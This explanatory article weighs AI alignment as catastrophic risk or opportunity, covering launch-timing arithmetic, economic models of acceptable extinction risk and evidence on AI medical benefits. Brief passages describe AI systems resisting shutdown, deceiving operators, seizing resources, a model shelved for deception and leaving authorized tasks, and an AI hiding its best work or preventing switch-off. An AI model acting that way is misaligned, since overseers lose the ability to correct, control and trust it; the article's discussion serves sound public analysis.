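# How the stakes of AI alignment should be framed: catastrophic risk or long-run opportunity

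## What is being compared, and why one decision can look both urgent and reckless

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, or goals that are good on reflection. The problem matters more as systems become more capable, and most of the argument about its stakes concerns superintelligence. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines superintelligence as AI that is far better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task where such superiority is possible. Such an AI might cure diseases and end poverty, if it tried to and people let it. It might also resist shutdown, deceive its operators and gather resources nobody meant it to have, because power is useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith most wants to avoid an outcome in which AIs that behave this way become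 the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead.

That outcome would be an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second part of this definition includes cases in which people survive. For example, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, describes a misaligned superintelligence that takes power, creates a future of almost no value, and conserves some humans much as humans have conserved giant pandas.

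To weigh a chance of catastrophe against a chance of something very good, many writers on AI alignment use expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-two chance of saving ten lives has an expected value of five lives. Most of the disagreement about alignment is over which values and probabilities to use, and some is over whether expected value is the right way to decide.

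### Two ways of stating the stakes

On the risk framing, alignment matters mainly for avoiding catastrophic, irreversible outcomes, and that aim should dominate decisions. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, holds a strict version of this view. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that events like extinction are so bad that even a 1% chance of one is "not acceptable". He repeated the figure the next year to 80,000 Hours (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*. Taken literally, this sets a limit on risk, and Bengio names no benefit that would justify a 1% chance.

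In the opportunity framing, alignment matters mainly because it makes very large future benefits possible. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable models. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he writes that one of his main reasons for working on the risks is that they are the only thing standing between humanity and a "fundamentally positive future".

Amodei nonetheless talks mostly about risk, because he expects market forces to deliver many of the benefits whatever he does, while the size of the risks depends on what people choose to do about them. Someone can therefore believe the opportunity makes the stakes large and still spend every working day on the risks, because extra work makes more difference there. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) is almost entirely about what could go wrong, but he still expects a "hugely better world"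 afterwards. Bengio, too, still wants the benefits. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million in funding, to build a safe "non-agentic" AI, meaning one that does not act in the world to pursue its own goals.

The two framings overlap because anyone who thinks the future could be wonderful has more reason to fear extinction. Extinction would kill some eight billion people and also prevent everything good that might have come later. On many moral views, losing that future is by far the larger loss.

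The two framings differ over a middle case, in which humanity keeps control of AI but misses its main benefits. Carlsmith sorts outcomes by two goals: Safety, which means no loss of control to AI, and Benefits, which means access to the main good things superintelligence could do. He calls getting both "victory" and getting Safety alone "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary. People on both sides want victory and dread the loss of control. They disagree about how much would be lost in a costly non-failure, and how much danger is worth running to do better. Avoiding catastrophe and gaining the benefits also overlap. If humanity gave up the benefits for good, the result might count as an existential catastrophe, since it could be a permanent and drastic loss of potential. Some of the benefits are also a kind of safety, since Carlsmith hopes above all for superintelligent help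 in making the next systems safe and in dealing with reckless developers.

### The decisions at stake

Each framing bears on at least four decisions but is not itself a policy. Someone's choice on one decision need not determine their choices on the others.

One question is whether to build superintelligence at all. Carlsmith keeps open the option of not building it, and notes that narrower AI systems or enhanced human minds might provide much of the same benefit, perhaps more slowly. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) doubts that alignment can settle the question. He thinks the danger lies in the power superintelligence gives whoever holds it, so a doomsday cult's system would be dangerous precisely because it obeyed the cult.

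Another question is when to deploy. A developer could reach the necessary capability and then hold back, a choice the philosopher Nick Bostrom models in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan separates state risk, which builds up with each month a powerful model is in use, from step risk, which developers incur by moving to a stronger one. A slower pace adds months of state risk and reduces step risk only if safety researchers use the time well.

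Another question is how much computing power to devote to safety. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among paying customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. He fits the model to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose worked example gives a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A company that did safety research before development could reduce that chance to 8%, but its customers would lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including everything from the first two. These figures follow from assumed inputs that nobody has measured. Still, a person who cared only about the benefits could well accept that trade, because a catastrophe would end the benefits too.

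The last choice is which alignment work to do. Nielsen's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, which helped set off a race toward superintelligence. Nielsen concludes that much alignment work reduces some risks while bringing dangerous capabilities closer, though he badly hopes he is wrong.

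### A ten-year delay, worked through

An invented example isolates the question of timing. Let a good outcome be worth 100 and a catastrophe 0. Launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and waiting ten years cuts the risk to 10%. Write c for the share of the good outcome's value that the delay itself destroys. Then:

- launching now is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80;
- waiting is worth 0.9 × 100 × (1 − c) = 90(1 − c).

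Waiting is better only if c is below 1/9, or about 11%. The value of c depends heavily on whose welfare is counted.

A person-affecting view counts the interests of people who exist now and gives no weight to bringing further people into existence. On this view, delay is bad because some of the people who would have benefited die before the launch. Bostrom adopts the view in his paper without claiming that it is the whole of ethics. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left and that people die at a constant rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, a year. After ten years, about 22% of today's people have died, so waiting is worth 70 and launching is better. Launching would be better even if the ten years removed the risk entirely, since waiting would then be worth 78.

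An impersonal view counts the welfare of everyone who might ever live. The same deaths still matter, but they are a tiny part of the total. If a good future would last ten million years, a ten-year delay removes about a millionth of it. On this view, waiting is worth 90 and launching now looks reckless.

Bostrom compares superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation may kill the patient, but the disease will if left untreated. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which the player was in no danger before picking up the gun. Which comparison fits depends on whether the patient is individual people, who are certainly dying, or humanity as a whole, which may not be dying, or may be dying much more slowly.

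Both views use the same calculation. With these risks, a ten-year wait is no longer worthwhile if what is at stake would be lost during the wait at more than about 1.2% a year. That rate is the death rate of people now alive on the person-affecting view, and mainly the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilization on the impersonal view.

That threshold also exposes a weakness in the case for launching. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which in a world of about eight billion is roughly 0.75% a year, well below 2.5%. The gap arises because he assumes the same death rate at every age. Deaths are actually concentrated in old age, so fewer of the people alive today would die in the first decade. At 0.75% a year, c is about 7%, and waiting is better on the person-affecting view as well.

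| What the delay costs | c | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now die at 2.5% a year | 22% | 70 | Launch now (80) |
| People alive now die at 0.75% a year | 7% | 83 | Wait |
| Ten years out of a ten-million-year future | about 0 | 90 | Wait |

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects to settling the matter this way. A heart patient consents to the operation, and Häggström thinks that launching superintelligence should likewise require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He complains that Bostrom never raises the point. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but Häggström replies that policymakers may read it as though it did.

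### The choices that divide the parties

The example has only two options, both of which end in a launch. A third option is never to launch, and its value is the baseline for judging the other two. Both launches would be worth the gamble if an ordinary human future were worth 3 on the same scale, but neither would be if it were worth 95. Bostrom stresses that the baseline includes aging, disease and other existential risks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly mean doom, and they call for a global ban on it.

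The table illustrates the choice of whose welfare to count. A strict impersonal view leads many people toward Maxipok, Bostrom's older rule of thumb that altruists should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. There are also positions between this view and one that counts only the welfare of existing people. Häggström points out that he is alive today and cares about future generations, so a sum that covers only the years existing people would live leaves out part of what they want.

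Curvature is the rate at which extra life or wealth loses value as a person gets more of it. The example leaves out the value of the ten ordinary years people live while they wait. This hardly matters if success means a lifespan of 1,400 years, as Bostrom supposes, and every year is worth the same. But if someone values the later centuries so little that the coming decade is worth a tenth of the whole good outcome, waiting gains ten points and the 2.5% calculation becomes a tie.

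Discounting here means pure time preference, or caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. It gives people a reason to hurry, because they mind waiting for a better life, but also a reason for caution, because they care less about distant centuries than about surviving the next few years. Bostrom finds that which reason is stronger depends on how much better life would be after a successful launch.

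The impersonal result depends on how long the good future would last. If it would last less than 90 years, losing ten of them would mean losing more than 11% of it, and launching would again be the better choice. Someone who doubts that civilization will last can therefore accept every moral premise of the impersonal view and still reject its conclusion here.

The example scores outcomes from 0 to 100, which leaves out the tails, meaning extremely bad and extremely good outcomes. Some futures might be much worse than extinction. If one failure in twenty is worth −3,000, the expected value of launching now falls by 30 points and that of waiting falls by 15, which is enough to make waiting the better choice even at a death rate of 2.5%. Extremely good outcomes could distort the calculation in the same way, and nobody has solid probabilities for either.

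The result also depends on what developers can learn by waiting. The example assumes that ten years of waiting cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, but Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If ten years cut the risk only to 18%, the largest acceptable c would drop from 11% to about 2.4%, and waiting would be the worse choice even at the lower death rate. However, the example also fixes the launch date in advance. Developers who used the time to test their systems could launch early if the results were good and wait longer if they were bad, but nobody could revise the decision after a catastrophic launch.

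## What benefits are expected from advanced AI, and which of them depend on alignment

The ten-year example gave a good outcome a value of 100 but did not describe that outcome. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is still the most detailed description of a good outcome by the head of an AI laboratory. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a very large number of AI systems that each outperform leading human experts, and guesses what they would achieve in their first five to ten years.

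Amodei is most confident about physical health. He predicts the prevention and treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases, and the elimination of most cancers. The biology writer Niko McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, picks these out as the boldest predictions. Amodei also thinks the human lifespan could double, to about 150 years, and that researchers could learn to cure or prevent most mental illness.

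He is hopeful but less sure about poverty. In what he calls a dream scenario, poor countries' economies grow by 20% a year. At that rate, if the population stayed the same size, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from about $2,000 to about $12,400 in ten years and reach today's American level of $75,000 in about twenty. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to help peace and democracy by default, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He admits that nobody has a good plan for how people would earn a living once AI does almost everything better and more cheaply.

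Other laboratory heads have made similar promises in less detail. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the American television program *60 Minutes* in 2025 that the end of disease might be within reach in about a decade. Sam Altman of OpenAI, in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s. He proposes solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

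Amodei's 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, suggests that the hoped-for benefits could arrive sooner. In a passage quoted on Glenn Lockwood's website, he writes that AI may be only one or two years from building its next generation without human help.

### From intelligence to longer lives

In his case for AI's health benefits, Amodei argues that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He believes a shortage of talent limits how many of these tools people find, because the same few researchers make such discoveries repeatedly, often on small budgets and often years later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that they could edit genes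 with it. If talent is the limit, a huge population of AIs doing research could find such tools ten times as fast, and humanity would get the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years.

Some of this is hindsight. CRISPR looks overdue because we now know it works, but bacteria have many other odd features that never became tools, and nobody in 1990 could have known which ones would. Successful researchers also attract money and good students, so their repeated success may not be due to skill alone. Amodei acknowledges that the tenfold figure is a guess.

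Experiments are the first thing that would slow the geniuses down. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal studies take months, and studies of people take years. Researchers can run many experiments at once, but they often need the result of one before they can design the next, so Amodei is very skeptical of getting a century of progress in a year.

Amodei accepts that bureaucracy slows clinical trials, but he attributes much of the delay to weak drugs. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and an effect that small is hard to tell from chance. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the drug's effect relative to the variation between patients, so a drug with five times the effect needs about one twenty-fifth as many patients. Regulators also move faster when a drug clearly works. Amodei's example is the mRNA COVID vaccines, which they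 approved in nine months.

Needing fewer patients does not always shorten the wait for results, though. Researchers could see whether COVID vaccines worked within months because the virus was spreading so fast that unvaccinated volunteers soon caught it, whereas aging takes decades. Amodei notes that scientists might double the human lifespan within his five-to-ten-year window without yet being able to tell. He hopes better animal models, cell models or simulations will let them find out sooner.

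A hypothetical example shows how much depends on trials. Suppose a drug takes four years in the laboratory and eight in trials and approval. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, the total falls from twelve years to 0.4 + 8 = 8.4, a saving of less than a third. If trials and approval also shrink to one year, which is roughly what Amodei expects for drugs that work very well, the total falls to 1.4 years. Even without faster trials, AI could send many more drugs into them at once, which would increase the number of cures, but people who are already ill care mostly about how long they have to wait.

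Finally, a treatment has to reach people. Amodei thinks medicine does better here than most technologies, because health systems generally use a drug once it exists. But many decades-old treatments have still not reached everyone who needs them, and some people refuse treatments that work. He is less confident about solving these problems than about inventing the cures.

### What researchers had measured by late 2026

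The best evidence from real patients concerns breast cancer screening. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women in *The Lancet*. In one group, radiologists read the scans with AI support. In the other, two radiologists read each scan without AI. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had also shown that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Earlier detection should save some lives, but these results don't show how many.

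Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has had more dramatic results in a less realistic setting. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or AI starts with little information and must choose what to ask, which tests to order, and when to settle on a diagnosis. This is harder than the multiple-choice exams on which AI already gets full marks. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, said in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

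*Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the main results of the study, which came out in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases. Physicians found it in 36% when they could use textbooks and the internet, and in 22% when they could not. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. A cheaper version of the system scored 81% on the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

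The comparison somewhat favors the AI system because the physicians were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 points out in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). The simulation also did not include treatment, so it cannot show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans to try the system on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but EconoTimes reports no start date.

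OpenAI's protein tests belong to a much earlier stage of medicine. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so designing a molecule that attaches to a chosen target is a first step toward a drug. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could do this with reasoning and ordinary computer code. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins for five targets. Specialized models then filled in the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. A partner company, Onava, tested 322 candidates, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets.

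For comparison, the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), cites a 19% success rate from the original paper on RFdiffusion, a model built only for protein design. The two figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough. OpenAI's models did better at changing molecules that already worked. When they redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins), 128 of 182 new versions bound to their target. Binding is only one requirement. Researchers have yet to test whether the proteins bind only to their intended targets, stay stable, have the desired effect and are safe, according to the Japanese site oaoage in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

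None of these results shows that anyone has lived longer because of AI, and none tests Amodei's main prediction, which concerns AI that runs whole research programs. An earlier OpenAI experiment comes closer to testing it. *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes how GPT-5 repeatedly revised a procedure for copying DNA, using the results of each round to plan the next. The final procedure produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of starting DNA, though scientists still carried out every round by hand. This is a large improvement to one laboratory method, but Amodei's prediction requires many such improvements, including some as important as CRISPR.

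The evidence also lags behind the technology. The models that did best in Microsoft's study were GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. Long medical trials will always report on systems some years old, so modest results are weak evidence against large benefits later.

Much of the favourable evidence and forecasting comes from companies that sell AI. Microsoft and OpenAI tested their own systems, and every laboratory head quoted above gains when investors, customers and legislators expect great benefits. Amodei said he had talked so little about benefits partly because he feared sounding like a propagandist. These commercial interests are a good reason to trust a randomized trial more than a chief executive's forecast, but they don't make the forecast wrong. Häggström accuses Amodei of motivated reasoning and thinks ambition drives him more than money does, but still agrees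 that the prospects for radical life extension "do look excellent" if someone builds an aligned superintelligence.

### Three ways the benefits depend on alignment

The opportunity framing depends heavily on the condition that advanced AI will bring benefits if it is aligned, and people use that "if" to mean different things. Alignment can make a system useful in the first place, make a developer willing to release it, or affect who gets the benefits.

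The benefits of AI depend less on alignment when people can easily check its work. The protein tests required very little trust in the model because Onava made the molecules and measured whether they bound, and the 287 failures took up some laboratory time. A model with hidden goals could still have produced 35 working binders. Alignment matters even less for the screening tool, which reads images and has no plans of its own, though it can make mistakes.

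Checking an AI's work gets harder as the task gets larger. Nobody can quickly test a treatment that takes thirty years to show its effects, or a plan for a national economy. If an AI runs a laboratory and also writes the reports, its operators may not notice that it has held back its best ideas or pursued something they never asked for. The benefits researchers have measured so far are therefore mostly the ones that depend least on alignment, while the largest ones Amodei describes depend on it heavily. This supports the opportunity framing, because alignment becomes more valuable as the hoped-for benefits grow. Today's successes are also weak evidence of whether the larger benefits would arrive safely.

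A developer may also hold back a useful system because it fails alignment tests. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that, according to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Customers did not get whatever benefits GPT-6.1 might have brought. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

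The case supports the claim that alignment work speeds up benefits, since a model that had passed would presumably have reached the public sooner. However, the claim holds only where developers refuse to release models that fail. A company with lower standards could have released the same model and collected the revenue, at least until something went wrong. Release decisions also depend on test results, and a model can pass a test without being aligned. If safety researchers improve a model's scores without improving its behavior, both the benefits and the danger arrive sooner.

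Who gains depends on whose goals the system pursues. A system that does exactly what its owner intends will share its benefits as widely as the owner wants. Amodei, for example, wants a coalition of democracies to take a clear lead in AI and then offer the benefits to countries that support its strategy, which he sees as a way to spread both prosperity and democracy. But under such a plan, a sick person's access to a cure could depend partly on their government's foreign policy, even if the AI were perfectly obedient.

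Sharing the benefits becomes a more pressing problem if most people can no longer earn a living by working. Amodei suggests that governments might pay everyone a basic income, or that an economy of AI systems might distribute resources based on some judgment that ultimately derives from human values. In the second case, what people receive would depend directly on alignment, which would have to include some standard of fairness as well as obedience. If alignment means only following instructions, it can make the benefits possible, but courts, taxes, elections and treaties would still be needed to distribute them.

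### Whether narrower tools would be enough

The argument for risking superintelligence is weaker if most of the benefits of advanced AI do not require it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, makes this case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would stop developers from building those systems and have them build powerful tools that people can control instead.

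Medicine gives him good examples. Of the three 2026 results, the only one from a randomized trial on patients involved a tool that does one job. RFdiffusion only designs proteins. Even research on aging has used specialized models. *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes OpenAI's work with the longevity company Retro Biosciences on a small version of GPT-4o trained for protein engineering. The proteins it designed produced a fiftyfold increase in markers of cells reverting to a stem-cell-like state. According to IBTimes UK, Microsoft has also said it wants AI with defined specialties such as medicine, which it calls "humanist superintelligence".

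Amodei answers that most of the speed would come from a "virtual biologist" that gathers better data, develops new instruments and runs new experiments, as well as finding patterns in existing data. He thinks people who see AI as a tool for analyzing data overlook this. In his view, a better tool would speed up one step of research and leave the others as slow as before, as with the drug that spends 0.4 years in the laboratory and eight in trials.

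Recent results give this answer some support, since a ban on general models would probably have slowed medical progress already. IT之家 reports that much of the improvement in MAI-DxO, Microsoft's medical product, came from the general-purpose models underneath, with some added by Microsoft's own software. General models are also catching up with specialized ones in protein design. On a computer test of building proteins around a fixed piece of structure, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the specialized model RFdiffusion, although GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

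But Aguirre objects to the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and these systems were general and fairly intelligent but mostly lacked autonomy. Onava's staff made the proteins, and scientists carried out GPT-5's experiments. To answer Aguirre, Amodei would need to show that the benefits require autonomy, and his own account of the bottlenecks makes that harder. If an experiment takes three weeks, a scientist who spends an afternoon reviewing the AI's plan adds very little delay. Human supervision would slow work done entirely on computers far more. It would also cause more delay if AI systems ran millions of experiments at once, because there would not be enough scientists to review them. Nobody has measured how long the delay would be in either case.

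Narrow tools also change the comparison in the ten-year example. A future with narrow tools and no superintelligence is better than launching now only if it is worth more than 80 on the same scale. Suppose such tools eventually gave people Amodei's 150-year lifespan. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring the 1,400-year lives that Bostrom supposes, and who values every year equally, would rate that future at only about 11. Someone who thinks 150 healthy years would be nearly all they could want might rate it at 90, and would have no reason to accept the risk of launching now.

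## How much extinction risk economic growth could justify, and how much to spend against it

People can disagree about how much more money would add to a comfortable life, just as they can disagree about whether 150 healthy years would be nearly enough. If someone who already lives comfortably would gain little from being fifty times richer, economic growth is a poor reason to risk extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk growth could justify. The figures below come from the 2023 draft; the final version appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

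### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simplest model, advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a yearly rate g and has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Society uses the AI for T years and then stops. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−δT), and if people survive, their consumption rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT) and stays there. Society chooses the T that gives the highest expected utility. Utility, written u(c), measures how good a year of life is at consumption c, and being dead counts as zero.

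To compare growth with death, Jones divides the monetary value of a year of life by a year's consumption. He calls this ratio v(c), and it equals u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u(c) is the utility of consuming c for a year and u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. If AI raises consumption at a rate g and has a probability δ of causing extinction each year, another year of AI brings a gain of g and an expected loss of δ × v(c). People should therefore keep using the AI until v(c) = g/δ.

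The value of a year of life comes from the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide how much to spend on safety. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people would pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Jones uses that figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is roughly 6 today.

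Suppose AI brings growth (g) of 10% a year, five times the American average since the 1870s. With a year of life now worth about six years' consumption, using AI at all makes sense only if the extinction risk (δ) is below 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. At δ = 2%, g/δ is 5, which is less than a year of life is already worth, so society should stop at once. At δ = 1%, g/δ is 10, so society should continue until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years' consumption. How long that takes depends on how fast extra wealth loses its value.

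### Why curvature matters so much

Jones uses a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

The curvature γ sets how quickly each extra dollar loses value. The constant ū makes life better than death, and Jones chooses it so that v is 6 today. When γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks toward zero as people get richer, so utility approaches ū but never passes it.

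For example, count today's American consumption as 1 and let γ be 2. Utility is then 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and could never exceed 7. The value of a year of life is v(c) = 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, which takes four and a half years at 10% growth. With γ = 1, v(c) is 6 + log c, and it does not reach 10 until consumption has risen 55-fold. The results for g = 10% and δ = 1% are:

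| γ | Years of use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Whether economic growth could justify a one-in-three chance of human extinction depends on a single number that describes how much people value extra money.

Jones also considers a version in which society runs the whole risk once, on the day it launches the AI. In one case, a successful launch makes everyone infinitely rich immediately. At γ = 2, Americans already have six sevenths of the maximum utility that consumption could give them. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, infinite wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven risk. But without AI, consumption would still grow by 2% a year, which is worth about half of the missing seventh. The largest acceptable risk is therefore one in fourteen,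 or 7.1%. For 10% growth it is 4.9%, so infinite wealth adds only about two percentage points.

With γ at 1 or below, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing" and thinks it fits with economists' habit of using a γ above 1. Rejecting an assumption only because of its implications is a weak argument, but there is some independent evidence. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite estimates from people's economic behavior, treat 0.7 to 2 as the reasonable range, and prefer 1.5. Those estimates are based on ordinary changes in income. Nobody has observed how people value a 55-fold increase, and Growiec and Prettner admit that applying such numbers to extinction is "uncharted territory".

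Curvature also makes the rich less willing than the poor to risk extinction for growth. Using the formula for γ = 2, someone who consumes $20,000 a year values a year of life at 2.5 times their consumption, and would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes $80,000 would accept at most 0.8%. At δ = 1%, everyone above about $63,000 would want to stop immediately, while the person on $20,000 would want to continue for another eleven years, assuming the growth reached them. By this reasoning, the executives of AI companies should be among the most cautious people. Growiec and Prettner suspect the opposite, and worry that the decision will fall to a few leaders whose careers suggest an unusual tolerance for existential risk.

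### What longer lives would add

Wealth has a ceiling in these models, but Jones finds that the answer changes if AI also helps people live longer. He supposes that a successful launch cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The largest one-time risks worth taking are then much higher:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
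|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Extra years give people more of the utility they already have, so they are valuable even to people whose utility is close to its ceiling. Suppose utility is roughly constant. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and the death rate has the same effect as further discounting. Without AI the two add up to 2%, which makes a lifetime worth 1/0.02 = 50 good years. If AI halves mortality, they add up to 1.5%, and a lifetime is worth about 67. A person who takes a 25% chance of losing those 67 years can expect 50 on average, the same as without AI.

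At γ = 3, then, halving mortality justifies a risk of about 25% by itself, and raising growth from 2% to 10% adds only one more percentage point. The economic case for accepting the risk from AI therefore rests almost entirely on medical benefits. This makes Aguirre's proposal to build narrower tools more important. If such tools could halve mortality without superintelligence, the remaining reason to launch it would be faster growth, which at γ = 3 would justify a risk of only about 1.6%.

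Jones assumes that extra wealth adds less value the richer people are, but that a person's 150th year is as good as their 50th, apart from discounting. Bostrom applies diminishing returns to years of life as well, which makes long lives a weaker reason to risk extinction.

### Invented risks and uncounted losses

Jones describes his yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up". This is a serious problem when γ = 1. If the yearly risk δ were 0.5%, society should use the AI for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50%. As δ falls further, the optimal total risk rises toward 63%, because society should run a safer AI for much longer.

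The conclusion depends less on the invented numbers when γ is higher. For a given γ, the total risk worth taking depends only on the ratio g/δ. Whatever that ratio is, the maximum is about 5.4% at γ = 2 and about 2.9% at γ = 3. Someone confident that γ is at least 2 can therefore say that a 10% chance of extinction is not worth taking for wealth alone, without knowing how fast the economy would grow or how dangerous each year would be. They would still need to know δ to decide whether to start.

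If alignment work lowers δ, the same formulas show what it is worth. At γ = 2, utility is 6 without AI. If society uses an AI with a 1% yearly risk for the optimal length of time, expected utility is 6.08, a gain of little more than 1%. With a yearly risk of 0.5% it is 6.31, and with no risk it approaches 7. Society therefore misses almost all the value of AI-driven growth unless the AI is very safe. This supports the opportunity framing, but it also explains why people who want the benefits might refuse to launch the AI. Cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% leads society to use the AI for longer, so the total risk it accepts rises slightly, from 4.4% to 5.3%.

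These results assume that people can switch the AI off on the chosen day and keep what they have gained. A misaligned superintelligence might prevent this, in which case the version with a one-time risk is closer to the real choice.

Another weakness is that Jones treats extinction as a collection of individual deaths. In his model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse and that his limits on acceptable risk may be too high for them. Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary reason for this intuition, which is that having children protects a family line against the death of one member but not against the death of everyone.

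The acceptable extinction risk can be much lower if humanity's survival has some further value that AI would neither increase nor reduce. With γ = 3 and halved mortality, the limit is 26.5% without this further value. It drops to 15% if the further value equals everything people would get from their own lives without AI, and to 3.5% if it is nine times that amount.

Counting future people does not always lower the limit, though, because they might benefit from AI too. Jones imagines a world that lasts 10,000 years, with a million births a year and no discounting. Halving mortality doubles the population from 100 million to 200 million, so a launch with almost a 50% chance of extinction would break even. But if what matters is how many people are alive at a time, the same world could double its population without any risk of extinction by having two million births a year.

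### A limit of 0.28%, or of 16%

Growiec and Prettner reach a far more cautious conclusion than Jones. In their preferred case, the curvature γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and the economy grows 30% a year with AI and 1.75% without it. They find that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%, even though they assume three times as much growth as Jones does and a curvature below 2.

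Most of the difference comes from the value Growiec and Prettner give to being alive. They set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results fit a starting level about 47,000 times that minimum. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or about $17 million at American consumption levels, compared with 6 years of consumption in Jones's model. No government uses a value close to $17 million, and people who drive to work or take dangerous jobs for extra pay do not act as if they valued their lives that highly. With a value of 6 and everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. Growiec and Prettner describe their results as robust to many choices of parameters, but they did not vary this one.

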